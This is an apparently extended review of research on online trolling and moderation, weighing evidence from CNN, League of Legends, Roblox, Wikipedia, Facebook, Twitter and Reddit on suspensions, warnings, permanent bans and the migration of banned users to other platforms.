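Cheng and colleagues studied 16.5 million CNN comments from December 2012 to August 2013, counting a post as trolling if other users had flagged it. They found that 26% of flagged posts came from people with no flag in an earlier discussion, and took this as a sign that ordinary users do much of the trolling. That is a fair reading, but the other 74% came from people who already had a flag. Neither figure is strong evidence for either side, because frequent commenters tend to get flagged eventually and the data didn't include flags from before December 2012.

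A better test compared pairs of users in the same discussion who had written equally many posts and had never been in trouble before. One user in each pair then had a post flagged. That user's next post in a different discussion was more than twice as likely to be flagged as the other user's (4.6% against 2.1%). The researchers attributed this to a lingering bad mood. But a first flag may also reveal who is more inclined to troll, since a clean record over a handful of posts is weak evidence of how someone usually behaves. The timing partly supports the mood explanation. The risk was highest when the next post came within five minutes and fell gradually after that, which a fixed trait would not explain. However, people with more self-control may wait longer before posting again, as the researchers acknowledge.

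The state of the thread was more strongly linked to trolling. When none of the first four posts in an exchange was flagged, a newcomer's fifth post was flagged 2% of the time. That rose to 7% when one of the four was flagged and 49% when all four were.

Finally, the researchers built a model to predict whether a post would be flagged. It reached an AUC of 0.74 using the five preceding posts, and 0.66 using the user's overall history of flags. Its AUC was 0.77 when it combined the preceding posts with the user's most recent behaviour, and only 0.78 when it also used everything else, including the full history. They concluded that the situation explains trolling better than the person does.

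That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had removed banned users, whose history should matter most, from the CNN data. The information about preceding posts also included whether the same user had written them, so some of the user's own conduct counted as "situation".

The result also concerns a different question from the earlier study, in which a user's first ten posts predicted a later ban with an AUC of 0.82. Whether a particular post is abusive depends heavily on the day and the thread. Over hundreds of posts, those effects average out, and differences between people become easier to see. A moderator can therefore have a fair idea of which users will offend over a year, even without knowing who will offend on a given day.

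### What game companies have reported

The best-known figures supporting the "ordinary users" view come from Riot Games, which makes the online team game League of Legends. Its staff coded players' chat messages from thousands of matches a day as positive, neutral or negative. GamesIndustry.biz's *Homophobia, sexism, racism reduced to 2% of League of Legends matches* quotes a post by Jeffrey Lin, who led the work, reporting that 87% of toxicity came from neutral and positive players "just having a bad day here or there". That leaves 13% for persistently negative players, the same figure that Slate (2014) gave. Two years later, Scientific American's *Can a Video Game Company Tame Toxic Behavior?* gave a lower figure from Lin's team, with about 5% of toxicity coming from the roughly 1% of players who were consistently toxic.

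These accounts don't explain the difference between 13% and 5%. Riot may have defined "persistent" players differently, or the players may have changed. The definition of toxicity matters even more. Lin described the negative behaviour behind the 87% as ranging from trash talk to offensive language that was not extreme. If 1% of players produce 5% of the toxicity, they are only five times as toxic as the average player. That difference would be surprisingly small for threats or racist abuse, but it is plausible for grumbling at teammates. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that ordinary players cause most of the everyday unpleasantness, but little evidence about who is responsible for the worst of it. They are also Riot's own numbers, mostly from talks and interviews, published without the data or definitions that outsiders would need to check them.

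Riot Games later reported in *An Update on Player Dynamics* that 95% of disruptive players across the industry are disruptive only sometimes, and 5% are consistently and intentionally so. This sounds similar to the earlier figure but measures the share of people in each group, and the company does not say how much of the disruption each group causes. Riot Games also reports that fewer than 10% of the players it penalised in 2021 received another penalty in the same calendar year. It presents this as proof that penalties work, but there was no comparison group, and a player penalised in December had only a few weeks to reoffend.

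People who work in moderation have a similar impression. Blackwell held workshops in June and July 2022 with 33 practitioners and researchers. One of them, Matthew Katsaros, had analysed reoffending at several platforms and said that repeat offenders were an "exceedingly small percent of people", although they dominate discussion. A research manager at Meta said that many violators stop after one violation and some education, and suggested giving them about 24 hours to undo the damage before a strike counts. A journalist disagreed, pointing out that only a third of the biggest spreaders of false claims about the 2020 US election had lost their accounts, and that the others were influential in later disputes.

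These views are compatible, because a tiny share of people can do a large share of the harm when each has a huge audience. But Blackwell recruited mainly through professional contacts, and the participants gave no data to support their estimates. A product manager at Meta said that platforms often can't tell a user who needs a second chance from one who is acting in bad faith on a seventh account.

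### Choosing which accounts to sanction

To prevent as many abusive posts as possible, moderators should give more weight to how much abuse an account produces than to what share of its activity is abusive. Banning every serial account on Reddit before it posted anything would have taken 21,000 bans and prevented 3.1% of the toxic comments from the accounts that Kumar and colleagues classified. Removing the 16,000 accounts with at least 100 toxic comments would have prevented at least 11% of all toxic comments. It would also have silenced some of the site's busiest contributors, so there is a good case for trying warnings and suspensions on them first.

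A ban is a poor tool for the many occasional offenders, even when it works perfectly. On CNN, more than 95% of users who had just been flagged for the first time were not flagged for their next post in a new discussion. A short delay before someone can post again, or hiding hostile comments before others respond, would address the situation directly. Cheng and colleagues recommend both measures, though they didn't test either. Hiding comments has no obvious counterpart in a private conversation with an AI model.

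An account's record can also help moderators decide how far to trust an automated flag. On Reddit, if a platform had given a strike for every comment scoring above 0.8, about seven in ten strikes would have been wrong for accounts with no very toxic comments on record. Those flags need human review before they lead to a penalty. For accounts with a record, the tool was right often enough to justify removing the comment quickly, but it was wrong more than a quarter of the time, which is too often for an automatic ban.

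An account's share of a site's total abuse matters less when it is pursuing one particular user. Among the 1.6 million Reddit accounts that received a toxic reply, 7% received several from the same account, and in one case a user followed another through 20 threads. Banning that user could end the problem for the target. For 3% of recipients, the toxic replies came from a crowd. A single comment doubting vaccines drew insults from 74 different accounts, and banning one of them would not have stopped the others.

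## Do warnings and suspensions reduce reoffending?

Sanctioning the right accounts may not change how people behave. The best evidence on suspensions comes from the two randomised Roblox trials. They compared one-hour with one-day suspensions after a first recent violation, and one-day with three-day suspensions after a second. Gleason and colleagues counted how many users broke any Roblox rule again before the trials ended.

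Longer suspensions reduced the reoffence rate by 6.7% in the first trial and 8.1% in the second, compared with shorter suspensions. These were drops of 1.8 and 3.8 percentage points. To keep one more user from reoffending, Roblox had to suspend about 56 users for an extra 23 hours in the first trial, or about 26 users for an extra two days in the second.

| Violations before the trial | Shorter suspension | Longer suspension | Drop in points | Relative drop |
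|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One hour or one day** | | | | |
| All users | 27.0% | 25.2% | 1.8 | 6.7% |
| None | 12.8% | 11.2% | 1.6 | 12.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 20.9% | 19.0% | 1.9 | 9.0% |
| 5 or more | 41.5% | 39.7% | 1.8 | 4.4% |
| **One day or three days** | | | | |
| All users | 47.2% | 43.4% | 3.8 | 8.1% |
| 1 to 4 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 4.4 | 14% |
| 5 or more | 53.2% | 49.6% | 3.6 | 6.8% |

Longer suspensions reduced reoffending by almost the same number of percentage points for first-time and frequent violators. The relative drop was larger for people with a clean record (12.6%) than for those with five or more violations (4.4%) because their reoffending rate was lower to begin with (12.8%, compared with 41.5%). The researchers' conclusion that longer suspensions work best on first-time violators is therefore true only of the relative drop. If Roblox wants as few users as possible to reoffend,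 a day's suspension does about as much good for a frequent violator as for a first-timer.

### How long the effect lasts

The longer suspension reduced reoffending most while it was still in force and the shorter one had ended, by 33% in the first trial and 26% in the second. Suspensions that kept everyone out would have reduced it far more, so some users had probably switched to another account. After two weeks the reductions had shrunk to 5.7% and 7.2%, and after three weeks to 3.1% and 4.6%.

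Gleason and colleagues took this to mean that the benefit lasts for at least three weeks. However, their rates are running totals of everyone who has reoffended since the suspension began, so an early gap carries over into every later figure. In the second trial, 38.2% of users with a one-day suspension had reoffended after a week, compared with 33.5% of those with a three-day one. After three weeks the figures were 63.0% and 60.1%. (These are higher than the rates in the table because the table includes people whose suspension began near the end of the trial, who had little time to reoffend.)

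Of the users who got through the first week without a violation, therefore, about 40% in each group reoffended in the next two weeks. The same calculation for the first trial gives about 23% in each group. The calculation is approximate because the three-week figures leave out everyone who joined the trial late. Still, it suggests that the longer suspensions prevented some violations in the first week and made little difference to behaviour after that.

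They also prevented few violations. Later penalties fell from 67 to 63 per 100 users in the first trial and from 162 to 157 in the second. These reductions came with 96 extra days of suspension per 100 users in the first trial and 200 in the second. The company lost little, because the total time users spent on Roblox did not change significantly in either trial.

All three researchers worked for Roblox at the time. Their results may not apply to the most serious violations, users under 13 or suspensions longer than three days, because the trials included none of these. A one-hour suspension could run out while the user was offline, although users still had to acknowledge a notice before playing again. For many people the shortest penalty was therefore little more than a warning, so the first trial comes fairly close to comparing a warning with a one-day suspension.

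### Why block length made no difference on Wikipedia

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors of the English Wikipedia after their first temporary block, using blocks from about 2006 to the end of 2017. They were blocked for personal attacks, harassment, edit warring (repeatedly undoing each other's changes) or other disruptive editing. To leave out accounts that existed only to cause trouble, the study included only editors with at least a month of activity and at least eight comments before the block.

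Moderators blocked 15.4% of these editors again within a week and 38.5% within six months. Thirty percent of the editors stopped commenting within six months, a third of them during the block.

The paper's introduction gives a lower reoffence figure of 18% for "established members" within six months, but doesn't define this group or explain the difference. The departure figures beside it match those for all 6,026 editors, which suggests that the 18% describes the same people. But the researchers' later analysis of reoffending includes at least 1,639 editors whom moderators blocked again within six months, or 27% of the sample. The 18% is therefore too low for the whole sample, and 38.5% is the figure to use.

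Half of all blocks lasted a day or less. Editors with longer blocks were no less likely to reoffend, either in the first week or over six months, but they were more likely to leave. Within a month, 30% had stopped commenting, compared with 24% of editors with shorter blocks. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how active the editors were and how long they had been on the site.

The Wikipedia and Roblox results could differ even if longer suspensions work equally well on both sites. The most important reason is that Wikipedia's moderators chose the length of each block, while Roblox assigned suspensions at random. If the moderators gave longer blocks to people who were more likely to reoffend, the longer blocks could have lowered those people's reoffending to the same level as everyone else's, and the data would show no difference.

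The Wikipedia study was also too small to reliably detect an effect like the one on Roblox. Its comparison covered about 5,000 editors, because it left out blocks that moderators had shortened. If longer blocks reduced reoffending by 7%, from 38.5% to about 36%, a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time, even if the editors were split evenly between long and short blocks.

The benefit on Roblox appeared mostly in the first week, which included the suspension itself. An effect that brief would barely show in a six-month total. So the Wikipedia result is good evidence against a large, lasting benefit from longer blocks, but it doesn't rule out a small, brief one.

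Platforms have also used very long suspensions, which neither study tests properly. In *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) explained why Meta, Facebook's owner, would stop imposing 30-day posting blocks so quickly. The blocks frustrated people who had made honest mistakes and taught them little about the rules. They also sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer, presumably because people who can't post don't get more strikes. Under the new system, restrictions typically begin at the seventh violation, though serious violations still bring immediate penalties. The reasoning is plausible, and the departures from Wikipedia support the worry about driving people away, but Meta published no data comparing the two systems.

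### Who reoffends after a first block

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also tried to forecast whether blocked editors would reoffend or leave. They paired editors who reoffended within six months with others who never did but had made at least as many comments and edits to comments after their block. A model that used how long editors had been on Wikipedia, how active they were and how widely they spread their conversations picked the reoffender 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the length of the block was also right 50% of the time, and one that used the reason for the block was right 52.9% of the time. Forecasting who would leave during a block was slightly easier, with 66.2% accuracy.

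These results are much weaker than the forecasts of bans on CNN, IGN and Breitbart. One likely reason is that every editor in the Wikipedia study was a first-time offender, so the model had no earlier blocks to learn from. On Roblox, a simple count of earlier violations separated users with a 12.8% reoffence rate from users with a 41.5% rate. The Wikipedia researchers advised against using their model to help moderate real users.

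Editors who reoffended after a block had exchanged more comments per day beforehand than those who didn't, and the comments they received came from a narrower group of people. That would fit a long-running quarrel with a few other editors, which a day away from the site is unlikely to settle. The most active editors were also the least likely to leave during a block. Blocks therefore tended to drive away people with weak ties to the community and leave the most committed members, who were more likely to reoffend.

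### What a warning adds

The Roblox and Wikipedia studies compare longer penalties with shorter ones. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a study of Facebook, comes closer to comparing a penalty with no penalty. It used 412 million public comments and posts by American adults from June to August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta.

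Facebook's software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules against threats and incitement to violence. Above one threshold, it hid the comment from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the user. If the user had recently broken a rule, it also blocked them from posting for 24 hours.

Comments just above a threshold are very similar to those just below it, so comparing their writers, a method called regression discontinuity, is almost like running an experiment. However, Facebook also deleted some comments below the threshold after user reports and spared some above it. To correct for this, the researchers divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered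 later violations by 0.05 per user, a deletion would reduce later violations by 0.1 per user.

Among Facebook users without a recent violation, those whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations (further comments that Facebook hid or deleted) in the following week. Deleting the comment and warning the user lowered this by 0.12, or about half. Over four weeks, the reduction was 0.19 violations per user. Most of the reduction therefore seems to have come in the first week, as on Roblox, although the four-week estimate is less precise and covers fewer people.

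Some of the early improvement came from users posting less. In the first week, they made 4.6 fewer comments than the roughly 13 they would otherwise have made. But violations fell by a larger proportion than comments, and by the fourth week the drop in comments was no longer statistically significant. Most users seem to have come back and broken the rules less often.

Separating how much users post from what they post matters because a user who only posts less can appear reformed. In *I'll be back*, Kapoor, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied Twitter accounts that were suspended around India's 2019 election and later reinstated. The 688 accounts that were active in both halves of the year posted 54% fewer tweets on average in the second half, but the content of their tweets hardly changed. Even the drop in volume is hard to interpret, because all 688 accounts were still suspended when the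 second half began, and part of the drop reflects time when their owners could not post.

For repeat offenders on Facebook, deletion, a warning and a day's suspension together reduced violations by 0.11 in the week after they could post again. The reduction was nearly the same for first-time offenders, who were not suspended. Over four weeks, the reduction was larger for repeat offenders (0.28 against 0.19), but the difference is well within the margin of error. The suspension had no clear extra benefit, although this evidence is weak because the two groups were different people.

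Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author, even in data on more than 700,000 first-time offenders. The obvious explanation is that hiding, unlike deletion, came without a warning, and people can't learn from a penalty they don't know about. Another is that Facebook hid comments at a lower score than it deleted them, and hiding might have had more effect if the comments had been worse. Because comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment in full view.

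Deletion also affected people who hadn't received a penalty. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment led to about 0.9 fewer later violations by other participants. The estimate is imprecise (the true figure could be from 0.2 to 1.5), but it fits the evidence from CNN that hostile comments lead to more hostile comments. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads.

These results reflect the combined effect of deletion, a warning and sometimes a suspension, so they can't show which part had the effect. An experiment on Twitter in the summer of 2020 tested a warning without any penalty. Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, waited for Twitter to suspend people who had used hateful language, then found 4,327 of their followers who had used a word from a list of hateful terms in at least 3% of their recent tweets. They randomly assigned most of these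 followers to receive one of six public warnings, which told them that Twitter had suspended someone they followed and might suspend them next. A control group received no warning.

In the week after the warning, the average share of a person's tweets that were hateful fell by 0.7 percentage points from about 7%, a relative reduction of 10%. After a month there was no significant effect. The warnings came from unknown accounts with about 100 followers, so one from Twitter itself might have worked better, though the researchers acknowledged that it might also have provoked a backlash. The word list is also a crude measure, because people can insult others without using any word on it.

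Fear of losing the account may not explain even this short-lived effect. The two messages that stressed the consequences of a suspension had the smallest effects, and neither effect was statistically significant by itself. The researchers suggested that a warning may simply make people think about their language. If so, the effect would fade as people forgot the warning, and repeated reminders might work better than a more frightening threat.

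### Does it help if a penalty seems fair?

Some criminologists argue that offenders are more likely to obey rules after a punishment they consider fair. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil looked for signs of this in what blocked editors wrote to moderators. Editors who apologised were less likely to reoffend, and those who challenged the moderators with direct questions were more likely to. Editors who used words such as "unfair" or "unjustified" also reoffended somewhat more, but this result fell just short of statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers compared editors with similar activity and experience.

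Successful appeals had the clearest link with better behaviour. Moderators shortened the blocks of about 15% of editors, typically by 22 hours, and these editors were significantly less likely to reoffend. The researchers suggested that a successful appeal makes the system seem fair. They thought it unlikely that these editors had done nothing wrong in the first place, because mistaken blocks are very rare on Wikipedia.

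A simpler explanation is that moderators are good at choosing whom to release. Wikipedia's policy encourages them to shorten a block when an editor admits the offence and convincingly promises not to repeat it. If moderators can tell sincere promises from empty ones, the people they release will reoffend less even if the release itself has no effect. Apologies may likewise reveal who already intended to behave. The researchers say their results are correlations. To learn whether early release itself reduces reoffending, Wikipedia would have to take appeals that moderators find equally convincing and randomly choose which to grant.

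The Twitter experiment did assign its wording at random, and the results point weakly in the same direction. The most effective message respectfully acknowledged the person's right to express themselves before mentioning suspension, according to *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2021). Hateful language fell by 15 to 20% among people who received wording of this kind, but the differences between the six messages were small enough to be due to chance.

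Who sends the message may matter too. Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million removal messages on Reddit and scored users' compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that compliance was 0.045 higher after a message from a bot than after one from an individual moderator, and 0.078 higher than after one from an account shared by a moderation team. Users were also most likely to cut back sharply on posting after a message from a team account. The researchers suggested that people take a bot's message less personally, and that they see a team account as an institution they can't argue with.

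However, the bots handled easier cases. About 55% of their messages concerned matters such as a new account or too little karma, compared with 18% for team accounts and 15% for individual moderators. Only 0.5% of the bots' messages concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with 7% of the teams' and 4% of the individuals'. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern within each type of violation, with a wider gap for harmful content than for formatting mistakes. Even so, bots may mainly catch the obvious cases within each type and leave the disputable ones to human moderators.

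Explanations seemed to help most when the user could easily fix the problem. After formatting mistakes, messages that explained the reasons for a removal were followed by fewer further removals. After harmful or illegal content, longer and more elaborate messages were followed by more removals. Moderators may write more to the people who worry them most, so the length itself may not be what leads to the further removals. Zhou and colleagues concluded that wording can do little to reform people who post harmful content, and recommended account-level sanctions for them. Their data support the conclusion about wording, but they didn't measure the effect of account-level sanctions.

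Many people who receive a penalty think the platform got it wrong. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) covers people who took a short course to erase a first strike between January and April 2025. In the survey at the end of the course, nearly half of those on Facebook said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. Some were probably making excuses, but explaining the rule could help people who hadn't known it, while those who felt misunderstood would need a good way to appeal.

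### Do most warned users really reform?

Social media companies often point to the share of warned users who don't reoffend as proof that warnings work. Bickert reported that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days, and concluded that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, from 2019, states that 94% of those who receive a first strike never receive a second. In 2023, YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings* reported that more than 80% of warned creators never violate its policies again.

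None of these figures has a comparison group, so they could look the same even if warnings had no effect. Suppose each of a million users has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking a rule in any given month. In January, 20,000 of them do and receive a warning, which they all ignore. About 96% of those users will still break no rules in February or March, because another accident within two months is unlikely, an effect known as regression to the mean.

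The study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how often Facebook users reoffend without a warning. Facebook's software left up comments that scored just below the threshold for deletion, so most of the people who wrote them presumably received no warning. First-time offenders in this group averaged 0.23 violations in the next week, which means that at least 77% had none. Deletion and a warning reduced the average to about 0.11, so at least 88% had none. Most of the people who had no violations after a deletion and warning would therefore have had none anyway. These numbers cover one week and one set of rules, so they don't provide a baseline for Bickert's 60 days.

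Roblox's results show that the percentage of suspended users who don't reoffend is little help in judging a penalty. In the first trial, 73% of users suspended for an hour had no further violation, as did 75% of those suspended for a day. Roblox could have reported that about three-quarters of suspended users don't reoffend, whichever of the two penalties it had used.

Companies also count only the violations they catch. If every warned user broke the rules once more and the company noticed one violation in five, 80% of them would appear to have reformed. Users who left the platform would also count as successes. Counting rules can hide further violations. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company gives no strike for most kinds of violation if the post is more than 90 days old.

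YouTube's percentages of repeat offenders aren't reliable measures of whether its penalties work. Before February 2019, a first violation brought a strike, which could mean losing live streaming for 90 days. After that, it brought only a warning. By the company's own numbers, 6% of people got a second strike under the old system, while up to 20% of warned creators violated its policies again under the new one. These figures don't show that the gentler approach tripled reoffending, because YouTube may have become better at detecting violations, and a second strike isn't the same as any second violation. They also don't show that warnings caused the other 80% to follow the rules.

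Both companies now also offer training. YouTube lifts a creator's warning if they complete a course and don't break the same rule for 90 days. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024) reports that people who erased a first strike by taking its course became less likely to break the same rule again, but doesn't say by how much. The courses are voluntary. Of the 7.1 million Facebook users who opened the notice about a first violation in early 2025, about 2.1 million (30%) finished the course. They probably cared more about their accounts than the other 70%, and might have behaved better without the course.

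Meta could test whether the course reduces reoffending by offering it to a random half of eligible users. It would then need to compare everyone who was offered the course, including those who ignored the offer, with everyone who wasn't. With millions of first violations every few months, even a small effect would show up quickly.

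## What do permanent bans achieve?

A permanent ban stops all of a person's abuse on a platform, as long as they don't return under another account. This is the simplest form of incapacitation. Researchers can't observe how the person uses the account afterwards, as they can when a suspension ends, so they have studied things like how the person's followers behave, how much attention the person still gets, and what some banned users do on other platforms.

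Much of the evidence that people cite in favour of bans comes from Reddit, which has closed whole forums while letting most of their members keep their accounts and post elsewhere on the site. These closures show how people respond to losing a meeting place, which may differ from how they respond to losing an account.

### Closing a forum

Between June and August 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) used Reddit posts from January to December 2015 to follow everyone who had posted in either forum at least five times. They matched each member with someone who used other forums popular with these members and whose account was about as old, active and well liked.

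| After the closure | Members of the closed forum | Matched users |
|---|---|---|
| **r/fatpeoplehate (22,211 members)** | | |
| Stopped posting | 21.2% | 10.5% |
| Deleted the account | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| **r/CoonTown (3,347 members)** | | |
| Stopped posting | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted the account | 21.3% | 13.4% |

If no account is in both categories, each closure drove away between 11% and 12% of members, on top of those who would have left anyway. The researchers acknowledge that some of them may have continued under other names.

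The study's best-known finding is that the use of hate words by members who stayed fell, compared with the matched users, by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. These hate words were the 18 or 23, depending on the forum, of its 100 most typical words that people mostly use to express hate. When all 100 words were counted, use fell by 82% and 59%.

The researchers appear to have counted everything members wrote before the closure, including posts in the closed forums, where hate words were most common. Closing the forums would have lowered that count even if nobody had changed how they wrote elsewhere, so these figures don't show that members became 80% less hateful in the rest of Reddit.

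Another result in the same paper supports this reading. Former r/fatpeoplehate members at least doubled their posting in 1,201 other forums after the closure, and former r/CoonTown members did so in 275. The use of hate words in those forums did not change significantly among either the newcomers or the people already there, though the test compared the forums only with their own earlier trend, not with other forums. Most of the hate speech seems to have disappeared with the closed forums rather than spreading to others. That was a success for Reddit, but it is weak evidence that the members had reformed.

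Reddit closed about 2,000 more forums in the "Great Ban" of June 2020. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) studied 16,828 regular members of 15 of the most popular ones over the seven months before and after. It compared them with 16,955 users of three large forums on similar topics, r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. Unlike the 2015 study, it measured only what members wrote outside the closed forums.

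After the closures, 15.6% of the members posted nothing on Reddit for seven months, compared with about 2% of the comparison group. Among the five forums with the most regular members, the losses ranged from 10% at r/ChapoTrapHouse to 32% at r/gendercritical, with 24% at r/The_Donald. Those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, but this was also true in the comparison group, so the difference may have had little to do with the closures. Members' comments outside the closed forums fell by 32%, but the comparison group's also fell, by 28%.

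Members who stayed became only slightly less toxic. Their average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell 4.1%, from 0.147 to 0.141, while the comparison group's barely changed. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same members, had no comparison group and reported a 6.6% drop. Most of the difference comes from its use of medians instead of averages.

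The average change was small, but some members changed much more, in both directions. About 5% of those who stayed became more toxic by at least 0.1 on the scale. Both papers describe this as a rise of over 70%, but that percentage is relative to the typical member's score. A user who went from 0.30 to 0.41 would be in this group, with a rise of 37%. About 0.2% of users in the comparison forums had swings of more than 0.25, while in some of the closed forums the share reached almost 6%. This suggests that some members did react badly to the closures, but only 16% of those who stayed became both more toxic and more active.

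The comparison group is far from perfect, because its members used large, general forums and were less toxic to begin with (0.120). The closures also came during the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder, which may have affected the two groups differently. Even so, 4% is probably a better guide than 80% to how people behave elsewhere on a site after losing a hateful forum.

### Banning leaders and celebrities

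Studies of banned individuals mostly concern people with large followings. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) examined three far-right personalities banned by Twitter: the commentator Milo Yiannopoulos in 2016, and the radio host Alex Jones and the comedian Owen Benjamin in 2018. The researchers collected 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban.

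Tweets about the three men fell by an average of 92%. Compared with tweets about three similar accounts that Twitter hadn't banned, the falls were between 64% and 81%. The comparison matters because people had been tweeting heavily about the scandals that led to the bans, and would have lost interest in them anyway. Some of the remaining fall is a direct result of removing the accounts, since people could no longer reply to them. Tweets that mentioned Jones's username, for example, dropped from 520 a day to three.

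The bans' effect on the ideas these men had promoted is less clear. The researchers estimated that the bans reduced the use of 13 of 20 associated terms and increased the use of the other seven. But the estimates depend heavily on how the model accounts for earlier trends. Tweets with one hashtag linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory fell from 159 a day to 58, yet the researchers estimated that Jones's ban increased them by 90%, because the model projected an even steeper fall without the ban.

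The men's most devoted supporters tweeted less after the bans, with median falls of 9% to 19%, and the toxicity of their tweets fell by about 6%. These figures compare tweets before and after the bans, so part of the drop in activity may come from supporters who were losing interest in Twitter anyway. Of Jones's 2,935 supporters, 42% posted significantly less, but 32% posted significantly more.

Three people are too few to show what usually happens. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) covers 165 bans of 101 influencers between January 2016 and September 2021. It measures how often people searched for each influencer on Google and read about them on Wikipedia, which reflects public interest wherever the influencer now posts. It compares the banned influencers with others who had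 not yet been banned but later were.

After a year, the bans had reduced Google searches for the influencers by 63% (the true figure could be from 46% to 75%) and views of their Wikipedia pages by 43% (from 24% to 57%). The researchers consider these low estimates, because a ban usually follows a controversy that makes people more curious. However, the influencers in the comparison group were later banned too and may have been growing more notorious, which would make the effect look larger than it was. Either way, the results are good evidence against the popular belief that bans make people more famous. They don't show how much abuse the influencers or their fans went on to post.

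About a third of these bans were temporary, and those reduced attention too. A platform may therefore not need to ban an influencer permanently to shrink their audience. However, the researchers classed a ban as temporary if the account was back by October 2021, so some of those bans may have been long.

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six operations in which Facebook removed many known members of hate organisations at once. Facebook left the accounts of the organisations' audiences alone, and on average these people went on to view and post less hateful content. Incapacitation can't explain the fall in their hateful posts, because they hadn't received any penalty. The followers closest to the removed members showed signs of a backlash, but *Disrupting hate* describes it as short-term. Both researchers worked for Meta and could use data that outsiders rarely see.

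Twitter banned many accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* covers a study of more than 500,000 users active between June 2020 and February 2021. The study found that the bans reduced misinformation on the site. However, false claims about the election might have become less common after the inauguration even without the bans. Misinformation is also a different problem from toxic conduct.

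### Where banned users go

Researchers still disagree about whether bans work overall. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) attributes some of the negative conclusions to displacement, in which banned users may move to platforms with looser rules and more radical content. A platform can therefore accurately report less abuse even if abuse has increased elsewhere.

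After Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate in 2015, some of its members moved to Voat, a rival site with looser rules, and set up a new version of the forum. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 of the original forum's usernames on Voat. They wrote that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and probably hadn't made the internet less hateful. That may be too pessimistic, because if those users came from the 22,211 members in the study, only about 7% moved under the same name. More could have moved under new names, and the study didn't measure how much hate speech there was on Voat.

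In 2021, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published a study of Reddit communities that moved to new sites, including sites of their own, after Reddit closed or restricted them. According to Cima and colleagues, users who moved became much less active on the new sites, but some became much more toxic and radical. The new sites also attracted fewer newcomers.

In another 2021 study, Ali and colleagues tracked people who moved to Gab, a social network with few rules, after Twitter or Reddit suspended them. Jhaver and colleagues report that these users became more toxic there. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in a summary, add that the users also became more active, and that researchers in studies of this kind look for Gab accounts with the same username as a banned Twitter account. That method selects people who cared enough to start again and wanted their followers to find them, so it misses anyone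 who gave up, and they may well be the majority.

Moving to another platform doesn't always make banned users more toxic. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared two groups on Gettr, a Twitter-like network popular with the American right. Twitter had banned the first group, while the second was made up of similar people who still used both sites. The banned users were more likely to stay active on Gettr, presumably because they could no longer use Twitter, but the two groups posted similar content. The median toxicity score on Gettr was 0.05 for the banned users and 0.04 for the others. The second group's median on Twitter was 0.09, about twice as high. One likely reason is that they met fewer political opponents to argue with on Gettr. The comparison includes no tweets by the banned users, so it can't show whether they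 had changed.

Studies of the original platform and studies that follow banned users elsewhere can seem to contradict each other even when both are right. Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people who each post ten abusive comments a month. Seven hundred of them give up, and the other 300 move to a smaller site, where each posts 20. A study of the original platform will find that these users' abuse has vanished, and a study of the 300 will find that theirs has doubled. Across both sites, the total has fallen from 10,000 abusive comments a month to 6,000. If each comment on the smaller site reaches a tenth as many readers, abusive comments from this group are read 94% less often.

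The real numbers are unknown, and a smaller audience doesn't always mean less harm. A threat posted where its target will never see it probably does less damage. But a small group of committed extremists may be more dangerous than a large audience of casual ones, especially if its members encourage each other to commit violence.

Closing an entire platform may do less than closing a forum. Parler, a network popular with Trump supporters, was offline from January 11 to February 25, 2021, after Amazon stopped hosting it. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of 112,705 people, weighted to represent American internet users. While Parler was down, activity on other fringe sites such as Gab and Rumble rose enough to increase total activity on fringe sites. Parler's users had good substitutes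 available, and many of their contacts were moving at the same time.

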